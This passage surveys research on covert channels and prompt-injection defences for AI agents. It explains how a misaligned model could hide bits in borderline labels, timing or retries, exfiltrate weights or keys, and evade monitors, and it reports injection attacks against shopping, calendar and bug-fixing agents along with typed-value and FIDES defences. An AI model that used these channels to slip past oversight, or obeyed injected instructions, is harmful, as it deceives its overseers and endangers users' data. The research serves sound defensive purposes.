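Choices between meanings are harder to remove than choices of formatting. Suppose 50 of the sorter's 1,000 daily emails are borderline, so that "urgent" and "normal" would both be reasonable. A misaligned model could use those labels to send 50 bits a day without any label being clearly wrong. Formatting rules can't prevent this, because the two labels mean different things and the company needs both.

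*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor may be unable to detect abuse of the freedom a format allows, even if it has the exact frequency with which each message should appear. In the paper's example, an agent sends one of 16 correct routes for an incident report, plus one spare bit. An honest agent sets the spare bit by tossing a coin, while a dishonest one sets it to a private fact that is true of half the reports. The dishonest agent reveals one more bit, but a monitor that has only the messages and the correct routes can't tell the two agents apart, because both choose the same routes and send each message with the same frequency. To detect the leak, the monitor would also need the private fact behind each message.

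### Canonical form in an experiment

Pandey and colleagues then tested a similar attack with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model read synthetic incident reports and wrote short messages giving the fault area, the severity and a summary. A fixed program read each message and chose one of the 16 routes. The reports also contained a private bit unrelated to routing. In the attack, a compromised sender had the model write up to 16 ordinary messages per report and used the private bit to choose which one to send.

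The receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.60%, only slightly below the honest sender's 98.90%. Monitors based on structure, characters or how surprising the text was did no better than chance. A monitor given the selection rule did better when it pooled 16 messages, but at its operating threshold it caught only 56% of the attacks. When the researchers changed the attack to preserve the usual message frequencies, the receiver still recovered the bit 97.7% of the time, and that monitor's performance also fell close to chance.

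Software stopped the attack by reducing each message to a canonical form, either the route that the receiving program would have read from it or "reject". This left 17 possible outputs. Recovery fell from 100% to 49.95%, about the level of a coin toss, and no routing decision changed.

This result depends on the task determining the correct output as well as on the number of outputs, since 17 outputs alone can carry up to log<sub>2</sub> 17, or about 4.1 bits. Once the report calls for a particular route, an honest message and a manipulated one reduce to the same word, so the sender can signal only by choosing a wrong route. Pandey and colleagues prove that if the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 within each route, the receiver can learn at most twice the error rate, in bits, beyond what the correct route reveals. With 1.4% of messages misrouted, the limit is 0.028 bits per message.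 The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key.

A sender that misroutes more reports can leak more information, but is also easier to catch if someone checks the routing. The method works only where the receiver doesn't need free text. In this example, the receiver didn't need the summary, and the canonical form removed it.

### Noise, budgets and replay

Many agents have to send ordinary messages, which have no complete canonical form. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor between an agent and the outside world that combines several partial measures. Its first stage removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts JSON fields in a fixed order. Later stages standardize spacing, punctuation and the choice between synonyms.

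Metere wrote programs that hid random bits in messages and measured how much the matching decoders recovered. In the default setting, the monitor completely closed the five text channels that its first stage handles, including invisible characters and field order. It detected every message hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and blocks of encoded data but let them through, because the stages that can alter or block such text only log their findings by default. With every stage enforced, measured leakage was zero on all text channels. That result covers only the encoders Metere wrote, with 20 trials for each channel and setting. An attacker with a different method might do better, since standardizing a list of known synonyms still leaves many ways to phrase a sentence.

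Adding noise reduces capacity because the reader can no longer be sure what the sender chose. If software flips a yes/no answer at random 10% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit to about 0.53, and carrying a 128-bit key takes at least 241 answers instead of 128. Honest users also get a wrong answer one time in ten, so noise is a poor defence for labels. It makes more sense for details that honest users don't rely on, such as exactly when a message is sent. Metere's monitor can add a random delay to each message. Its stronger setting releases messages at a constant pace, which reduced the measured timing leak to zero, whereas rounding the send times left about a fifth of it. However, these delays make messages arrive later.

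Random values are also useful where a canonical value would be unsafe. Some numbers used in internet connections must be unpredictable, because an attacker who guessed them might hijack the connection. But if a data centre's operator chooses them freely, the operator can hide a message in them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that replaces these numbers with random ones generated jointly by the operator and an inspector, so that neither controls the result. The gateway would also remove signals in the timing of data packets. The researchers have not yet built it, and the design leaves the content of the messages to later checks.

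One such check is to run the model again and compare the outputs. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) addresses a compromised server that hides a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in its replies to users. Even without tampering, two runs can differ slightly because the software picks tokens at random and rounding errors vary. The method estimates how likely each token is under this normal variation, which limits how far the server can depart from the model's normal output and so how much it can hide. It does not protect against a model that has learned to hide messages in its text, because the second run would contain them too.

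Metere's monitor limits the remaining hidden information by giving each destination a budget of bits that refills at a fixed rate. The monitor estimates how much hidden information each message could carry and deducts that amount. For a block of text in base64, a common encoding that uses 64 characters, it deducts up to 6 bits per character. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The estimates are deliberately high, so a legitimate attachment can also use up the budget. Metere points out that even a strict monitor leaves one bit, because the agent can always choose whether to send anything.

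### Certified limits on covert signalling

*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) presents CLBC, a protocol meant to turn such measures into a guarantee. A message between agents counts only if a small verifying program accepts it. The program checks the message's schema, its canonical form, its link to earlier messages, and a proof that the sender followed the agreed procedure. When several answers are acceptable, the protocol is meant to select one using public random numbers that the sender can't choose.

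Tailor proves that the total leakage is at most the information in the permitted content plus an allowance for everything the verifier doesn't fully control, such as timing and tool use. If the limits for each turn are *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub>, ..., the limit for a whole conversation is their sum, even if the agents adapt their signals as they go. The allowance is an assumption, so if the developer underestimates how much information timing can carry, the certified limit is too low by the same amount.

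If the rules leave *M* equally acceptable choices, and the agents can use them reliably as signals, at least log<sub>2</sub> *M* bits can get through, however tight the format is. Each borderline email leaves the sorter two acceptable choices, so it can carry one bit until someone adopts a rule for deciding such emails.

Tailor's measurements of "decoder advantage" fit this result. Decoder advantage is how much more often a decoder identifies the hidden state than it would by always guessing the most likely one. The advantage was zero in tightly controlled tests. In broader tests with small open models, it was 0.02 for summarization but 0.35 for planning and negotiation, where many different messages are acceptable.

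The full protocol compares less favourably with simpler defences. Unrestricted messages gave an average advantage of 0.315. A schema alone reduced this to zero, and the share of exactly correct results rose from 62.5% to 83.3%, so most of the measured benefit may come from fixed fields. Tailor argues that the proofs matter against attackers who adapt. That may be true, but the proofs take a median of 27.5 seconds per turn. Proving only about one turn in six keeps the delay on the other turns under a millisecond.

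### Limiting what goes in

All of these limits apply to the output. A separate limit comes from what the model has read, since a model can't reveal a secret that it never received. The data-processing inequality states this precisely. Suppose a secret *S* affects the agent's internal state *T*, and *T* alone determines the output *Y*, possibly with some randomness. Then

$$I(S;Y) \le I(S;T)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Processing can lose information about the secret or rearrange it, but it can't create any.

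Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026), in *L3M*, use this inequality in Appendix C of their paper. L3M is a system for running AI agents with limited permissions, written in the programming language Lean, which can also check mathematical proofs. The appendix describes a design for limiting information flow that isn't part of the implemented system. For each kind of private data, such as payroll records, the design counts the bytes that enter an agent and the bytes that the agent sends after reading any. The leak of that kind of data is then at most

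$$\min(\text{bytes in},\ \text{bytes out})$$

An agent can leak no more information about a secret than the size of the secret or the size of its output, whichever is smaller. An agent that reads a 16-byte key and then writes a novel can leak at most 16 bytes about the key, and one that reads the whole payroll and sends one byte can leak at most one byte about the payroll.

The limit is the smaller of two running totals, the private data the agent holds and the bytes it has sent. In the paper's example, an agent holds 64 bytes of private data and sends two requests of 50 bytes each. Adding up a separate limit for each request would give 50 + 50 = 100 bytes, more than the agent holds. Using the totals gives min(64, 100) = 64 bytes.

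The design counts data when the agent reads it, while software can still tell what kind it is. Once a model has used payroll data to write a paragraph, nothing marks which words depend on that data, so the design counts every later message in full against the limit for each kind of private data the agent has read. The limit holds only if the system accounts for every route into and out of the agent, so data from an unrecognized source is treated as private by default.

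Eisenach and colleagues also describe a pattern that lets an agent use private data while revealing very little. A private agent holds the secrets but has no network access, and a public agent has network access but no secrets. The private agent sends a short request, the public agent researches it and returns a menu of *N* options, and the private agent replies with the number of its choice. The choice reveals at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits, or one byte for a menu of 256, however much the private agent has read. The initial request also reveals information, so a long and detailed one would defeat the purpose. The public agent has to understand the options on its own, because any explanation from the private agent would reveal more.

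### Channels outside the schema

A schema limits what the answer contains, but a reader may also see when it arrives, how long it is, how many calls the model made and whether any of them failed. Suppose the email sorter can try up to four times before the software gives up, as in Verma's tests, and an outsider can see how many tries it took. Three possible labels on each of four tries, plus complete failure, make 13 outcomes, which raises the capacity from 1.58 bits to 3.7. If the outsider can also distinguish 16 response times, each answer can carry up to 4 more bits, and the schema permits all of this because every label is valid.

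The company can close most of these gaps outside the model by releasing labels in batches at fixed times, keeping the retry count private, and treating every failed email the same way. A failure is still visible as one more outcome unless the software replaces it with a default label, and "normal" is a risky default for the reasons given earlier.

Agents that use the web reveal more through their behaviour. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied websites that try to learn about a user's private question by watching what the user's agent does. The agents leaked information unintentionally, because they opened the links that seemed relevant to the question. In a test with four possibilities, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, the choice of link identified the correct one in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. The number of requests gave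 73.5%, their order 67.9%, and their timing 58.6%.

Over a series of such choices, the website could reconstruct the main concepts in a question with an average score of 0.89 out of 1. Four existing defences for agents changed the score by less than 0.03, because no individual request contained anything private. Liang and colleagues reduced it to 0.39 by having software download a fixed amount of material, chosen independently of the private question, and letting the agent select from the local copy. This resembles a canonical form for behaviour because what outsiders see depends much less on the private question, although the score of 0.39 shows that some dependence remains.

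### Bits and harm

Capacity limits work best when the secret is large. Suppose a model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, or 800 billion bits. Sending them out through the sorter would take about 500 billion emails, while sending a stolen key would take only 81. A single label could answer a yes/no question, such as whether a company is about to be sold, for someone who knew what to look for.

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that a small leak no longer implies little harm when the confined program is a capable model. Lampson's confined program had no reason to pick out the most damaging fact in a customer's records, but a capable model might do so and use the channel's whole capacity to send it. The model and its accomplice may not need to agree on a code in advance if both can work out which fact matters most and how to signal it. The argument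 is theoretical, and it is unclear how well current models could coordinate without prior contact.

According to Schroeder de Witt, capping a channel's capacity limits harm only if at least one of three things is true: the sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak, the sender and receiver have no shared way to settle on a harmful fact, or the capacity is smaller than the information content of the most harmful fact. The last condition is very hard to meet for yes/no facts. A medical diagnosis that applies to one person in a hundred carries only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is nearly always no, so limiting an agent to one bit per patient wouldn't protect the diagnosis.

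An AI can also do harm without leaking information, so anyone proposing to restrict a possibly misaligned AI to answers of a few bits has to consider what those answers decide. If a program pays an invoice whenever a model returns "true", the model controls the payment with one bit. It can misuse that bit without an accomplice or a hidden message, and the capacity is the same whether the invoice is for ten dollars or ten million.

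## Typed values as a barrier to prompt injection

The email sorter can only output a label, so the worst a planted email can do is change that label. Most people also want an email assistant to reply, book meetings and pay bills, which requires tools. If the same model reads strangers' emails and can use the tools, a planted instruction can make it use them for the attacker. Splitting the job between one model that reads the emails and another that uses the tools avoids this, provided that nothing the first model passes to the second can contain an instruction.

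### One model reads, another acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A privileged model chooses the actions and is never given untrusted text. An ordinary program called the controller runs both models, carries out the actions and stores the results in variables.

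Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores the text as VAR1 and returns only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the reply as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model writes a sentence ending in "VAR2", and the controller replaces that name with the summary on the user's screen. If the email said "delete all my emails", the privileged model would never receive that instruction, and the quarantined model might try to follow it but has no tool for deleting emails.

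The user still reads the summary, and Willison points out that a hijacked quarantined model could use it to trick them, for example into pasting scrambled private data into an attacker's website. He calls the solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and a single mistake that lets text through defeats it.

The design also rules out many tasks, because a model that can't read a variable can pass it on but can't base a decision on it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, calls a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls completes it whatever the data are. "Send my three latest emails to a colleague" is data independent. "If one of my three latest emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" is data dependent, since the right action depends on text that the privileged model can't see. In AgentDojo,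 a 97-task benchmark that simulates an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack, the paper classifies 5% of the office tasks as data dependent, compared with 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks.

Willison's original proposal already included an exception to this. If the quarantined model only sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of them and then show it to the privileged model. Later descriptions of the design often omit this exception, although *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) mentions it.

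### Letting numbers and choices through

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues developed the same idea into a general method in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The quarantined model may send the privileged model only integers, floating-point numbers, booleans and enums, or records and short lists made up of these types. Free text has to stay in variables. The model provider's structured-output setting enforces the schema. The privileged model can send anything to the quarantined model, because the quarantined model has no tools for an attacker to misuse.

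Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a special case called map-reduce. In the map step, a separate quarantined model reads each document and returns one value, such as the boolean in their invoice example. In the reduce step, either an ordinary program or a privileged model combines the values. A program should ideally use an operation that one bad value can't shift much. If a privileged model combines them, software must first check that every value has the agreed form.

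As with the email sorter, reading each document separately confines an attack to that document. In one example, a quarantined model turns each résumé into fields such as years of experience, and the system ranks the applicants. An instruction hidden in a résumé can inflate that applicant's years of experience, as an ordinary lie could, but it can't lower anyone else's score.

### Three agents under attack

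Jacob and colleagues tested their method on three agents, each with an ordinary and a defended version. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes when not under attack.

| Agent | Model | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
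| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

**Shopping.** In WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products, the agent has to find and buy one that fits a request. The attacker is a reviewer who wants the agent to skip the right product. In the defended version, a quarantined model reads each review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged model works with the median of each score and the number of reviews. The median contributes a good deal to the protection because one hostile review among many barely moves it, though someone with enough fake accounts still could.

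The unchanged utility is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent probably had little need for the reviews. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some, but the user's request specifies attributes and a price, which the agent could read elsewhere on the product page. The defended agent also still reads the rest of that page as ordinary text, so a seller who planted an instruction in the product description would bypass the integers.

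The calendar agent described earlier arranges meetings by email. The researchers tested it on week-long calendars for 200 fictional people, grouped into pairs. In the attack, the other person in the pair answers every email with a request for the user's whole calendar. In the defended version, a quarantined model turns the emails into a list of time slots, each an enum value. The privileged model compares the slots with the calendar and either proposes new times or ends the exchange. A separate model, which never sees the incoming emails, writes the reply.

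To detect leaks, the researchers put a marker word in every event description and searched the agent's emails for it. The test catches an agent that copies event descriptions into an email, but would miss one that encodes information in which times it proposes or how it orders them.

The protection also has a gap after the meeting is settled. The quarantined model stores a description of the meeting in a variable, and the agent copies it unread into the user's calendar. The privileged model reads the calendar whenever it schedules something, so an instruction hidden in the description could reach it the next time, unless the text is still marked as coming from a stranger. The experiment didn't test this because it scheduled only one meeting per pair.

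**Bug fixing.** The agent receives a bug report that anyone could have written and must repair the program. The test used 180 real reports from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. In the defended version, a quarantined agent reads the report, explores a copy of the code and fills in a schema. The schema has one enum with about fifty kinds of bug, another for the expected size of the repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each place is recorded as a file number, a first line, a last line and an enum value for its role, such as "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior".

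A planning model reads these values, examines a clean copy of the code and writes three possible repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, compares the plans and returns the number of the best one. The privileged agent then makes the repair. The judge lets the report influence the result without any of the report's text reaching the privileged agent. At this step, an attacker can at most make the judge pick the worst of three plans, none of which the attacker wrote.

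Utility still fell by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of ordinary language in real bug reports. The schema can convey the location and rough type of a problem, but not what the program should do instead. For example, a user might report that a function rounds prices up when the tax office wants them rounded down. "Calculation error, file 212, lines 40 to 44" directs the privileged agent to the right lines, but someone who hasn't read the report might see nothing wrong with them.

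Jacob and colleagues note that 45.0% is close to the 48.0% that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored on SWE-bench Lite without a defence, and they expect stronger models to help. They developed the schema through considerable trial and error on a separate set of bugs.

### What the zeros measure

Each experiment used a single fixed attack text. The shopping agent received a safety alert in capital letters claiming the product was a banned substance. The calendar agent received a request for the data with an assurance that the sender was trusted. The bug fixer received a polite thirty-word request to create an extra file. A determined attacker would try many wordings, so the attack success rates for the undefended agents are probably too low.

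Jacob and colleagues say that the design guarantees the zero attack success rates and that they ran the attacks only to confirm this. Text that never reaches the privileged model can't influence it, so the result shows that the researchers built the separation correctly. None of the three attacks was designed to exploit the numbers and enum values that do reach the model.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* gives some reason to think current models still need this protection.

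In that 2026 study, only 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 standard injection attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-5.2. Yet the same model, working as a bug fixer, obeyed the request for an extra file 98.9% of the time. This is probably because a bug fixer is supposed to follow the bug report, so one more request in it looks like part of the job. Training a model to ignore suspicious instructions helps less when its task requires it to follow instructions in untrusted text.

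### Can a number carry a command?

The security argument for typed values rests on four claims:

1. To take over the privileged model, an attacker has to get an instruction into the text it reads.
2. The attacker can influence that text only through the typed values.
3. Software ensures that the values really have the agreed types.
4. No value of those types can express an instruction.

The claim that a takeover requires an instruction is true largely by definition. Jacob and colleagues count an attack as prompt injection only if it makes the model abandon its task, and they exclude attacks that feed it false information. An attacker who gets the bug fixer to rewrite the wrong file has caused harm without breaking the guarantee. In the 2026 study of GPT-5.2, attacks that used forged data instead of instructions succeeded 49.1% of the time against the undefended agent and 25.0% of the time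 against a two-model system that kept untrusted data in variables. The attacks on the two-model system worked because they caused the quarantined model to extract the wrong values.

Depending on the whole system, an attacker may have ways in other than the typed values. The product descriptions and the calendar entries are both examples. In the bug fixer, the repository may be another, since the privileged agent reads the code and its comments directly. That is safe only if the attacker can write bug reports but can't contribute code.

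The system needs to enforce the types on every path, including error handling. Some decoding engines silently ignore parts of a schema, and a commercial model can return a refusal message that doesn't follow the schema. If the controller forwards that refusal to the privileged model as an error report, the attacker regains a free-text channel. A safer controller would replace every failure message with the same fixed code.

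Jacob and colleagues argue that an instruction needs some free text, which a number can't contain. This is clearly right when an ordinary program receives the number. For example, a program that compares a review score with a threshold treats a given score the same way whatever the attacker intended by it.

A language model, however, processes numbers as text. The numbers 114 and 109 are the standard character codes for "r" and "m", and "rm" is a command that deletes files. A long enough list of such codes can spell out any instruction. For the attack to work, the privileged model would have to recognize the numbers as character codes, decode them and follow the instruction without being prompted to. That seems very unlikely for a shopping agent that receives two medians. It is somewhat more plausible for a coding agent, which routinely handles character codes and might receive dozens of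 integers at once.

Jacob and colleagues implicitly accept this point, because they cap list length to prevent what they call decoding attacks. This cap isn't enough if the integers have no maximum, so the controller should also check ranges. In the bug fixer, for example, it can reject any line number beyond the end of the file. Short lists and small ranges leave too little room for a useful message, so the argument no longer depends on how the model interprets numbers.

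A system's designer can also make a value into a command. Costa and colleagues suggest letting a quarantined model read an email and choose from a list of tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. If the privileged model carries out whichever task is chosen, an attacker who controls the email can trigger any task on the list. The enum prevents the attacker from adding tasks, so the potential harm depends on the most harmful task the designer included.

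Enums carry a further risk if their labels come from outside. Jacob and colleagues require the designer to vet every label in advance, but a developer may want the quarantined model to choose among the user's folders, the guests at a meeting or the products in a shop, and build the list from whatever names exist at the time. Anyone who can name a product can then write a label that the privileged model will read. The bug fixer has a similar weakness. The quarantined agent sends a file number, but software converts it into the file's path, which is text that somebody chose, before the privileged agent sees it. Passing only the number would remove this risk but give the privileged model less information.

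Short text is riskier still. For coding agents that need to use unfamiliar software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose having a quarantined model reduce the documentation to a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. They say only that an injection is unlikely to survive this, and a name like "ignore_all_and_run_setup_sh" would fit within the limit.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) go further in *Twin Agent* and drop the types. They argue that untrusted content is too varied for a schema fixed in advance, so typed interfaces take a lot of manual design and often lose too much utility. Instead, one agent reads everything and sends short written hints to a second agent, which has the tools. The reading agent can see what the second agent has done so far, so each hint needs to contain only what is missing for the next step. Software truncates or blocks hints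 that are too long and runs a detector for injected instructions on the rest. They report high utility and resistance to attack on software repair and on tasks involving many tools.

Their security depends on the observation that attacks on the strongest current models seem to need long texts. The thirty-word request that GPT-5.2 obeyed 98.9% of the time is a reason for caution, although the second agent may be less likely to follow a hint than a bug fixer is to follow its report. A boolean needs no such assumption because it can't contain an instruction. As a developer moves from booleans to long lists and then to short text, that guarantee weakens and security depends more on the model's resistance to injected instructions.

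### FIDES and labels that follow the data

The calendar agent was vulnerable because it saved a stranger's text as ordinary calendar text. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, attaches labels to data so that information about its origin is still available in later steps. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it.

When a model combines several pieces of data, the result gets the strictest combination of their labels, so anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. For the calendar, the label would have to stay with the entry in storage until an agent next reads it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that restrictions on data have to remain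 enforceable across tasks and between agents.

A runtime monitor, which is ordinary software that allows or refuses each action a model requests, checks the labels before every tool call. It applies two basic rules. An action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, can go ahead only if the model chose it without having read untrusted data. The model can send data only to people who are allowed to read it. A developer can require both rules or accept either one, depending on the tool.

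Under these rules, an agent that reads a single untrusted email is then allowed to do little else. FIDES therefore hides data in variables, as Willison proposed, but only when reading it would make the agent's labels stricter. For example, the privileged model can see an email's trusted date, while the untrusted body stays in a variable. If the model needs the body, it can either open the variable, which triggers the restrictions, or ask a quarantined model a question and specify the type of the answer.

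FIDES is meant to record that type as part of the label. Because it ranks types by capacity, a rule can treat an untrusted boolean more leniently than an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues show how this would handle the request to check three emails for a meeting:

1. The privileged model fetches the emails, which go into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, and specifies a boolean answer.
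3. It opens the answer and learns one bit.
4. If the answer is true, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants, which go into a second variable.
5. It creates the calendar event from that variable without reading it.

An attacker who controls one of the emails can make the boolean true when it should be false and supply the details of a fake meeting. The attacker can't make the agent forward the mailbox, because the privileged model receives only one bit. Using even that bit technically breaks the rule against acting on untrusted data. Costa and colleagues propose relaxing the rule for this case, arguing that a boolean alone is unlikely to carry an attack.

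### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo against an ordinary agent and an agent that could use variables but not read their contents. They paired every user task with every attack in the same environment. The attacks used planted text written by someone who knows the agent's tools. All three agents in the table used GPT-4o. The utility figures were measured without attacks and averaged over the four environments.

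| Agent | Successful attacks, no monitor | Successful attacks, with monitor | Utility, no monitor | Utility, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| Variables only | 0 | 0 | 46.5% | 45.9% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The monitor stopped every attack even for the ordinary agent, so the zeros in that column are due to the label rules. Without the monitor, FIDES let 21 attacks through because nothing stopped the privileged model from opening an untrusted variable and continuing as usual. A much simpler defence, in which the model discards the tools it won't need before it starts, let through about as many (20).

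With the monitor enforcing the rules, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, the lead grew to 16 points (60.8% against 44.4%), mainly because o1 handled variables better. Some of the scores overstate the agents' ability, however. The agent that never looked inside variables completed a few tasks by guessing, for example by assuming that the only bank transfer on 1 January was the New Year's gift the user had asked about.

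The attack counts also depend on how an attack is defined. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successful attacks against the monitored FIDES. The researchers excluded cases in which the monitor had blocked the action, the rules had permitted it, or the planted text had changed only what the agent said. In one case of the last kind, the text made the assistant enthusiastically recommend a particular travel destination, which a user who booked a trip on that advice might consider a successful attack.

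These results don't test the typed channel. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the version they evaluated because they found it unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. In that version, the privileged model could specify a boolean output, but only the prompt made the quarantined model return one. The answer also kept the untrusted label of its source data, and the rules in the experiment checked trust and permitted readers, with no exception for small types. The 8-point gain therefore comes from hiding data selectively and from questions whose answers the privileged model passes on without reading. The evaluation did not measure how well an agent performs when it may act on an enforced boolean.

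*MAS-Guard* (2026) later implemented that stricter version when it rebuilt FIDES as a point of comparison. The privileged model saw only booleans and enum values, while longer results stayed in variables until the final delivery. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reused only FIDES's label rules, applying them to AgentDojo's standard GPT-4o agent together with the benchmark's built-in defence. The attack success rate was 0.6%, but the agent completed only 33.2% of tasks. With a more detailed set of rules that checked the origin of each argument, 0.9% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5% of tasks. These results suggest that labelling the agent's whole context as untrusted after one bad email blocks too many legitimate tasks. Typed answers are one way to avoid labelling the whole context.

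Another option is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues, from the same Microsoft team, extended FIDES so that the agent takes the rules into account when planning and can ask the user to vouch for a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The new agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and, without human help, improved the completion rate by up to 9%. A rule that accepts untrusted booleans has the same effect as the user's approval, but without anyone looking at the email.

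### What an observer can still infer

For secrecy, Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES's labels can enforce a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> be two versions of the system's data that contain the same public information but different secrets, written *d*<sub>1</sub> =<sub>L</sub> *d*<sub>2</sub>. Let *g* be the combined effect of the steps that the agent actually took when it started from *d*<sub>1</sub>. Explicit secrecy requires that

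$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

Repeating the same steps with different secrets must produce the same public results. An agent that pastes a diagnosis into a public message fails this test, because a different diagnosis would produce a different message.

The test doesn't consider whether the agent would have taken the same steps if the secrets had been different. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a private email for a test result and, if it is positive, to look up nearby clinics on a public website. Repeating the search with a different result in the mailbox would send the same words, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy. The website's owner still learns from the visit that the result was positive. The proof also leaves out timing and the size of network messages.

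A stronger property, non-interference, would require the agent's public results to stay the same when it is rerun with different secrets and chooses its own steps. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because, in practice, once the agent had used a tool that might read something private, it could no longer use any tool that might write something public. The leaks they accept can be substantial over many steps. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the links an agent opened were often enough to reveal a user's private question to a website.

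Typed answers make agents more useful but also make this problem worse. An agent that never reads its variables takes the same steps whatever they contain, so its choice of steps reveals nothing about them. Once the agent is allowed to read a boolean and act on it, anyone who can see what it does next may learn the boolean's value.

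## False answers in the correct format

The values that reach the privileged model can be false even when no instructions reach it. A type check tests only the value, not the email, file or web page it describes, so the email sorter's checker must accept any of the three labels for any email.

A false value can arise in three ways. In the invoice checker described by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the model might mistake a delivery note for an invoice, the file might be a convincing forgery, or the file might contain a hidden instruction to answer "true". The program that receives the answer can't distinguish these cases, but they need different remedies. A more accurate model would make fewer errors, and a model that resists injection would ignore the hidden instruction. Even a model that reads perfectly would still report a good forgery as an invoice.

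Text fields have the same weakness. In an example from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. A quarantined model writes the summary, and a privileged model sends it without reading it. One of the emails contains an instruction that makes the summary come back empty. An empty string is valid, so the agent calls the right tool with the right recipient, and the colleague gets a blank message. A minimum length would catch an empty summary, but not one that leaves out an email. Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that also requires the message's content to come from trusted sources, but that would block accurate summaries of strangers' emails too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also concludes, through a formal argument, that separating the two models stops injected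 tool calls but not injected content in a value that the plan uses.

### Would a person have believed it too?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker who gets a file marked as an invoice could have done the same by supplying an actual invoice. Likewise, a job applicant can rise in a ranking by sending a particularly good-looking résumé. On this view, a narrow output limits an injection to the effect of an ordinary lie, which organizations already have to deal with.

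This is right about what the attacker can achieve, but it leaves out the risk of being caught. An applicant who falsely claims twelve years of experience makes a claim that an interviewer can read and check. With an instruction hidden in white text, the applicant can get the same number extracted from a résumé that honestly lists two years, and the interviewer will see nothing wrong with the document. The injection is therefore less risky for the applicant than the lie.

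A lying source is harder to classify as an attack on the model. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading application that monitors social media. Even if typed values protect it from injection, someone could mislead it by flooding the site with negative posts about a stock. The paper calls this "arguably distinct from prompt injection". Suppose a quarantined model correctly scores the sentiment of each post as negative. The agent then makes the mistake of treating the posts as good evidence about the company. A developer can make this mistake less likely by defining fields narrowly. For example, a model can judge from a document whether it claims to be an invoice, but it needs other records to judge whether the money is owed.

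People also fall for false reports. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026), a fake press release about Emulex in 2000 cut the company's market value by $2.2 billion within 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in three minutes. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) begins its study of trading agents with that hoax.

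The study's main agent, built on GPT-4o-mini, reads price data and news about a stock and answers "buy", "sell" or "hold" with a number of shares. Fabricated information changed its decision in 62% of 3,750 runs, while planted instructions changed it in 14% of 3,000 runs. The decision never changed in 150 runs without an attack, so random variation doesn't explain these changes. Two short false reports about company executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time.

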